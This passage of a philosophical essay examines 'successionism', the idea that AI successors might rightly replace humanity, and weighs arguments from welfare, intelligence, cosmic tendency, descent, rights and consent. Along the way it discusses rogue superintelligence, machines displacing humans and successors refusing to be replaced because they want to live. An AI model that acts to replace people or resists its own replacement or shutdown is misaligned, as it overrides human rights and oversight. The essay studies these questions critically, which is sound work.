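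The second reason is more persuasive, but it doesn't support copying Josie. A machine that guarded frozen human embryos until the Earth was habitable again would serve the same purpose better, and would not need anyone's voice or gestures. Imitation also makes it harder to tell whether the heirs are conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest giving them a limited lifespan and seeing whether they try to postpone death, but a robot that imitated humans might do this without being afraid.

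The philosopher Alexandre Erler responded in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024). He worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, and that the effort might be better spent on preventing it. He also doubts that their plan would work if AI were the threat. They had suggested that a network of robot heirs might stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering, but Erler answers that friendly AI capable of that should also be able to stop the rogue system from destroying humanity. Yet he grants that it might be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case, so his most important question is what a world of unconscious heirs would be worth.

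He allows that a person might survive as an unconscious robot, if memories and beliefs can exist without experience and having the right ones is enough for survival. But he asks how many of us would want extra years in a state like sleepwalking, even if we wrote a novel that nobody would ever consciously read or learned to play the piano brilliantly. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep making advances in science and culture with no conscious observer. He doubts such a world would have much value, and thinks the case for creating heirs would be far stronger if they were conscious.

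In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say we can try to prevent extinction and prepare heirs at the same time. They add that an AI designed to save us could also go wrong, so safety is a problem for Erler's preferred plan as well as theirs. These are fair answers to his first two objections, though money spent on robots is not available for vaccines. On the worth of unconscious heirs, they largely concede his point. They say the heirs' value would be directed towards preserving our heritage and creating new forms of life that could become conscious, so much of that value depends on later experience.

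They also suggest that the heirs could be hybrids, with digital devices connected to brain organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue. This might make consciousness more likely even by Seth's standards, since Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports that he is open to consciousness in AI systems that are in some relevant sense alive. But heirs more likely to be conscious would also be more likely to suffer.

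## Which successionist positions are consistent

Even if we could prove that a successor was conscious and happy, we would still need a reason to let it take our place. Successionists have offered four main reasons: the successors would have better lives or experiences than ours, they would be more intelligent, the universe tends towards them, or they would be our children. A position is consistent, though not necessarily true, if its holder can accept everything that follows from her reason and doesn't dismiss other people's values on grounds that would also undermine her own.

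| Question | Welfare or experience | Intelligence | Cosmic tendency | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can its defenders dismiss love of humanity as a product of evolution? | Only in part | No | Perhaps, but they have little else to appeal to | No |
| Does rejecting speciesism lead to replacement? | Only with further premises | Only if cleverer minds count for more | No | No, because human children are heirs too |
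| Does it infer that succession is good from a forecast? | No | Often | Yes | No |
| Would the value ever be safe with one successor? | Only if no much better life is possible | Only near an upper limit | No | Yes, if later machines are still our heirs |
| Would aliens do as well as our own machines? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it entitle anyone to replace people against their will? | Not unless rights count for nothing | Not unless rights count for nothing | No | No |

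### If evolution explains our attachments

A successionist may say that people love humanity only because evolution made them that way. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) presents the best-known argument of this kind, though its target is moral realism. A creature that felt stronger duties to strangers' offspring than to its own would leave few descendants, so we should expect most people to feel the opposite. If we had evolved more like lions, men might sometimes feel called upon to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them. Street claims that we inherit simple tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, as a chimpanzee may feel about a threat to its young, rather than finished moral judgements. These tendencies then shape the judgements we reach by thinking.

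Street asks realists how evolution is related to the facts about value that they believe in. If there is no relation, she compares trusting our values to letting the wind and tides steer a boat to Bermuda, where we might arrive, but only by luck. Careful thought can't fix this, because we can only test some of our values against others, and the same forces shaped them all. Realists may answer that evolution favoured ancestors who could detect facts about value. Street offers a simpler explanation. The feeling that we should return favours helped our ancestors because of what it made them do, much like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It would have helped them whether or not we really should return favours.

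The same reasoning applies to what successionists value. We would expect a species that relied on intelligence to admire it, and animals that sought pleasant experiences and tried to stay alive and conscious to leave more descendants than indifferent ones. Anyone who dismisses love of humanity because it evolved should therefore also doubt that intelligence or experience is valuable. The problem is worse for Moravec, since love of offspring is among the first things evolution would produce. Verdon may do better, because wanting more entropy gave our ancestors no advantage. But a belief without an evolutionary explanation can still be false, and hardly anyone shares this one.

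Street concludes that realism is false, and that what is valuable depends on our attitudes and on how well they survive when we test them against one another. On this view, an attitude is not suspect merely because it evolved. Many people start with a love of humanity, and if it survives their reflection, it is as respectable as their other values. A successionist who uses Street's argument against love of humanity leaves out her conclusion.

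The best reply to Street is that we know some things about value by feeling them. Someone who burns her hand seems to discover that the pain is bad just by having it. Street answers by citing patients who report, after certain drugs or operations, that they still have the same sensation but no longer mind it. If pain is only the sensation, it is hard to see why it would be bad for a patient who had come to enjoy it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feeling it dislikes it, its badness depends on the creature's attitude.

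Realists such as Nagel and Parfit can accept that pain is bad partly because we dislike it. They only need to deny that its badness depends on what we believe about value. If a guru persuades a man with a kidney stone that agony is good, the man still has a reason to take a painkiller. This seems right, and it makes the badness of pain more secure than anything else successionists appeal to.

Some utilitarians try to defend more than this. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that one defence of objective ethics against Street also resolves Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and benevolence, in favour of impartiality. Evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our families, but less easily explains the principle that everyone's good matters equally. If they are right, a successionist who cares about welfare could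 dismiss love of humanity and keep her own view.

Guy Kahane replies in *Evolution and impartiality* that this argument defeats itself. Evolution can explain the conviction that suffering is bad as easily as it explains love of one's children. If the explanation discredits the love, it discredits the conviction too, and an impartial person no longer has a reason to prevent anyone's suffering. Kahane thinks that if utilitarians find a way to defend the conviction, their argument against partiality fails.

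A successionist could answer that pain is a special case because we feel its badness directly, while a mother has no comparable experience of it being right to favour her own child. But someone in pain feels only that it is bad for her. She can't feel in the same way that a stranger's pain matters equally, or that a trillion pleasant lives are better than ten billion. The successionist needs more ordinary moral convictions to support those claims, so she can't demand that only her opponents give theirs up.

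Crisp (2025) returned to the debate in an article with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's. He finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarianism once we examine what makes someone the same person over time, but he also argues for more scepticism, partly because peers disagree. Egoism's weakness matters little here, because a mother who favours her child isn't relying on a theory about her own identity.

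### What the charge of speciesism can show

Singer's objection to speciesism rests on equal consideration of interests, the principle that an interest counts equally whoever has it. Under this principle, if an AI can suffer, its pain matters as much as an equally bad human pain. This gives the AI moral standing without taking any away from humans.

Men did, however, lose about half their share of the vote. If a trillion conscious AIs existed, giving their interests equal weight might mean that human interests rarely prevailed. This is a better argument than the charge of speciesism alone, but it relies on adding up interests across individuals, and a minority that is always outvoted can still have rights. It also applies only once the AIs exist, because declining to create an AI doesn't discriminate against it, just as a childless couple don't discriminate against children.

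Someone who values intelligence can reject speciesism and still rank a superintelligence above us, because she judges by ability, not species. But she gives up the idea of equality that made the charge of speciesism persuasive. Singer supports that idea by citing Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over other people or their property.

The successors might not believe in equality either. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. One is that species with less sentience should have fewer rights and resources, which Van Belle says is also called speciesism. He is highly confident in this suggestion, though he admits that there is no empirical evidence for any item on his list. Anyone who accuses humans of speciesism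 should object equally to a successor that held this principle.

### Hume's gap and Huxley's lichens

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. To validly infer from facts that something is good, we need a premise that connects those facts with value. Neither Sutton's four-step forecast nor Verdon's account of how matter captures energy includes such a premise.

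The biologist T. H. Huxley made a related argument in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misled people because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic plants. He also observed that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. Evolution may explain how our good and bad tendencies arose, he argued, but it gives us no new reason to prefer the good ones.

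Huxley concluded that ethical progress depends on fighting the cosmic process. He compared society to a garden, which survives only because the gardener keeps out plants that would otherwise take over. His conclusion seems to go too far. If nature is no guide to what is good, the fact that a process is natural is no reason to fight it either. But his point about lichens is enough to answer anyone who thinks machines would deserve the future because they could take it.

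Verdon could fill the gap by adding that whatever the universe tends towards is good. But then he would have to call the lifeless, uniform state of maximum entropy good too. If he calls only the part of the process that produces intelligent systems good, he is valuing intelligence, and the universe's tendency does nothing to support his view.

Another problem with the appeal to inevitability is that succession either will happen whatever we do, in which case nobody needs to help it along, or needs our help, in which case we can still refuse. Forecasts do affect what we should do, but they don't make the predicted outcome good. Someone who was certain of succession would have good reason to try to make the successors kind, just as doctors who can't save a patient try to make him comfortable without concluding that his death is a good thing.

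Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" applies to critics of successionism too, so the long survival of horseshoe crabs doesn't show that we ought to value intelligence less. Klotz avoids this inference by using such facts only to challenge the empirical assumption that general intelligence is good for the species that has it.

### When the successor meets its own successor

If a better mind may always replace a good one, each successor is as replaceable as we are. Suppose that each new kind of mind is worth ten times as much as the last, and that each handover has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of leaving nothing of value. A handover then multiplies the expected value by 0.9 × 10 = 9, so anyone who maximises expected value will always go ahead. After ten handovers, the expected value is about 3.5 billion times the original, but the chance that anything valuable remains is only 35%.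 After fifty, that chance is about 0.5%, even though each handover looked right on its own.

Replacement eventually stops if there is a limit to how good a mind can be. With a 10% risk of losing everything, a handover is worthwhile only if the next mind is more than about 11% better (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, no agent can score above 1, so no successor could be more than about 5% better than an agent that scores 0.95. If value were proportional to this score, that agent would not be worth replacing. Welfare may have a limit too, but nobody knows where it is.

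A successionist may reply that no successor needs to last, just as no runner in a relay race needs to keep the baton. This position is consistent, but it changes what counts as a worthy successor, which would have to be willing to build its own replacement and step aside. It would have no more security than we have. If it could properly refuse because it had its own plans and wanted to live, then we could refuse for the same reasons.

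Van Belle thinks a superintelligence might treat humans well because it hopes its own successor will treat it the same way. He calls this "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity. The idea gives a machine a reason for restraint only if it cannot prevent successors from arising and its successor is likely to follow its example. A machine that reasoned this way would hope for a world in which stronger minds let weaker ones live, which is the opposite of what a successionist recommends.

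Welfare and intelligence would be just as valuable in aliens. If aliens with better lives than ours wanted the Earth, a successionist who cared only about welfare would have the same reason to make way for them as for our own machines. And if aliens were going to fill the galaxy with happy minds anyway, there would be much less need for us to build any.

Someone who values descent can prefer our own machines to aliens and still count the thousandth generation of machines as heirs. But Moravec also valued the machines' likeness to us, which might be gone by then. The heirs also may not care about the relationship. Van Belle suspects that human societies developed concern for parents because the old passed on knowledge, and he doubts that artificial minds would feel they owed their creators anything.

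### Rights and consent

People have rights over their own lives and homes that don't disappear when someone else could put them to better use. A large family might get more out of a widow's house than she does, and they may offer to buy it, but they may not move in without her permission. A right can have this effect without being absolute. Most people would let a hiker break into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard, but the justification is that the hiker might otherwise freeze to death, not that the hiker would enjoy the cabin more than its owner does.

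*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans, while remaining open to a future in which digital species replace us. Successionists can oppose violence without requiring consent, because people can be displaced without anyone hurting them. If a village's shop, school and doctor's surgery all close, the last villagers may choose to leave, but their choice doesn't show that they agreed to the end of the village. Similarly, people might stop having children because machines had made human life too expensive.

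It is also unclear whose consent would be enough. A majority can set taxes for everyone, but few people think 51% of humanity could vote to sterilise the rest. If each person decides only for herself, replacement may never be complete. Suppose 99% of ten billion people choose artificial heirs, while the other 1% and their descendants have three children per couple. That group starts at 100 million, grows by half each generation, and exceeds ten billion after twelve generations. Unless agreement is even closer to unanimous, or those who refuse lose the resources to raise families, respecting consent leads to humans and machines living together.

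Later generations can't consent. As Carlsmith points out, even if everyone in one generation settled the values of the future democratically, they would be a tiny fraction of those affected. This objection applies to locking in human control as well as to handing control to machines. It is mainly a reason to avoid irreversible choices, and human extinction may be the clearest example.

### The same tests for human partiality

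People who side with humanity face similar questions, including whether by "humanity" they mean the species. In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, Panickssery considers uploading her family to a computer and simulating their descendants' evolution at enormous speed. She thinks this might be acceptable if the uploads really were her family and the computer simulated every intermediate life in full. She values her children for themselves, not just for the grandchildren they might produce. She is therefore attached to particular people and their descendants, whatever their bodies are made of.

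Enhancement is a harder case. Panickssery thinks she might agree to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. Two identical posthuman civilisations could then deserve different responses from her, because one grew out of us by steps that people endorsed and engineers built the other from scratch. She can accept that, just as a person who keeps a dead friend's ring can reject an exact copy. But each generation might also endorse heirs slightly more artificial than itself until nothing biological was left, and by her own standard that could be acceptable too. She seems to oppose sudden or unwelcome replacement rather than machines as such.

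One of her readers suggested that most people might eventually regard deliberately having an unenhanced child as abuse. Loyalty to humanity would not help parents who wanted such a child, since the people trying to stop them would also be human. The parents would need a right to have the child, just as humans would need rights against a successor.

Attachment also tends to weaken with distance. If someone's concern for her descendants halved with each generation, after ten generations it would be about a thousandth as strong. Her partiality would then give her strong reasons to protect humanity for a few centuries, but hardly any to prefer humans to machines in the distant future, when most of the lives at stake would exist. Another of Panickssery's readers suggested dividing the universe, with everything within a billion light years going to ordinary human life and the rest to impartial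 transhumanists. Someone replied that people now alive don't want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of another person's utopia. That is a fair objection to taking the risk, but it wouldn't apply if humans could share distant galaxies safely.

Partiality does not permit cruelty to conscious AIs either. Parents may pay for their own child's piano lessons while other children go without, but they may not take another child's food. *Eigenism* (2026) tries to block the utilitarian case for replacement by building partiality into moral weight itself. It proposes that wellbeing carries moral weight only if it is connected to a community. On this view, trillions of contented minds shut away in data centres would not outweigh human civilisation. But a hermit in agony has few connections, and his agony seems to matter as much as anyone's, so connection explains why we have special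 obligations to some people better than it explains who matters morally.

Finally, a biological origin can't justify partiality, because of Hume's gap between is and ought. Lewis refused to base value on instinct for the same reason. If partiality is meant to be an objective truth, Street's argument also applies to it as much as to any other evolved conviction. Partiality is easier to defend as something people care about and still endorse on reflection.

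### The strongest consistent successionism

The most defensible position combines concern for welfare with a requirement of consent. On this view, we have some reason to create artificial minds that would live well. If everyone freely chose to create such minds instead of having children, until no humans were left, nobody would have acted wrongly, and the outcome could be better than a human future.

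Someone who holds this view can't rely on forecasts. She also can't dismiss other people's love of humanity as a relic of evolution while trusting her own evolved convictions. She has no reason to prefer machines for being machines. Uploaded or enhanced humans, or aliens, would be just as good if they could live equally well on the same resources. Where there is room for both humans and machines, she has no welfare reason to remove anyone whose life is good. The successors would be replaceable on the same terms as we are, though they could refuse to be replaced. If they felt nothing or were miserable, her reason for creating them would disappear, so she should want to check for this before anything irreversible happens. She also has to accept that humanity may never end if even a small minority keep having children.

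A successionist who can't accept that could drop the rule of consent and maximise welfare instead. This position is also consistent, but it permits people to deceive or sterilise their neighbours whenever the gain in welfare is large enough, and it permits the machines to do the same to one another later. Shiller and Sutton both want change to be voluntary, so neither could accept this position.
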